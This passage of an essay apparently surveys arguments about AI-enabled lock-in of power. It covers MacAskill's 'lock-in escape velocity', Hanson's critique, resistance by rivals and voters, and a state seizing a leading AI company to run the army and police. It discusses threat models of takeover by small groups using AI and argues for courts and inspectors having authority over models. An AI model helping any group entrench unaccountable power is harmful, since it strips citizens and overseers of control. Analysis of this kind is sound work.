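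The rulers would not need to achieve all this at once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Whether this works depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% in every stage, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, and it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

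MacAskill adds that rulers might design new generations, human or artificial, to approve of their rule, so that they would hardly need to use force. A distribution of power, however unequal, could also become permanent without a single ruler if new technology made defence much easier than attack. Each group could then keep what it already held.

These are mostly arguments about what would be possible. Finnveden and colleagues say so, and their strongest claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. They think reaching such agreements would be a much larger obstacle than the cost. But MacAskill considers it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects this lasting, mainly because people in power have so often tried to entrench themselves.

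The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that MacAskill confuses two processes. An immortal power might take over and forbid change, or competition in a stable world might gradually favour whichever values spread best. Trammell and Patel's patient savers illustrate the second process. Competition could make extreme savers dominant without keeping any particular family dominant, since a family that began to spend would be overtaken by one that kept saving.

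#### Rivals, voters and the power to seize

Most powerful people, including today's politicians, generals and billionaires, would lose out if a small group took control of everything. 80,000 Hours counts their incentive to resist among the main reasons for hope. However, they could stop such a group only if they noticed in time, and some might join it in return for a share. Their resistance also protects better against a single ruler than against a small class that rules together.

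Voters have another advantage at the start, because they already control governments that can tax. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and elected politicians could win votes by promising to share out the wealth of a few AI owners. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution, including confiscation, if democratic control lasts.

Legal ownership gives little protection against a state that wants to seize property. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models worldwide. Patel says the government also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private companies' production. He thinks a single leading company is an easier target for such threats than several equal ones. An AI company could escape this control only if the state came to depend on it, or if its owners gained influence over the officials who gave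 the orders.

When a state seizes a fortune, it also gains the power that came with it. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government control of AI companies could make it harder for a company's leaders to take over and easier for officials to do so. If a president confiscated the leading AI company and used its models to run the army and the police, wealth might become much more equal while power became more concentrated than before. Dividing the shares among citizens would not prevent this if the president still controlled the models. Courts, the legislature and independent inspectors would each need enough authority over the models to stop an unlawful order.
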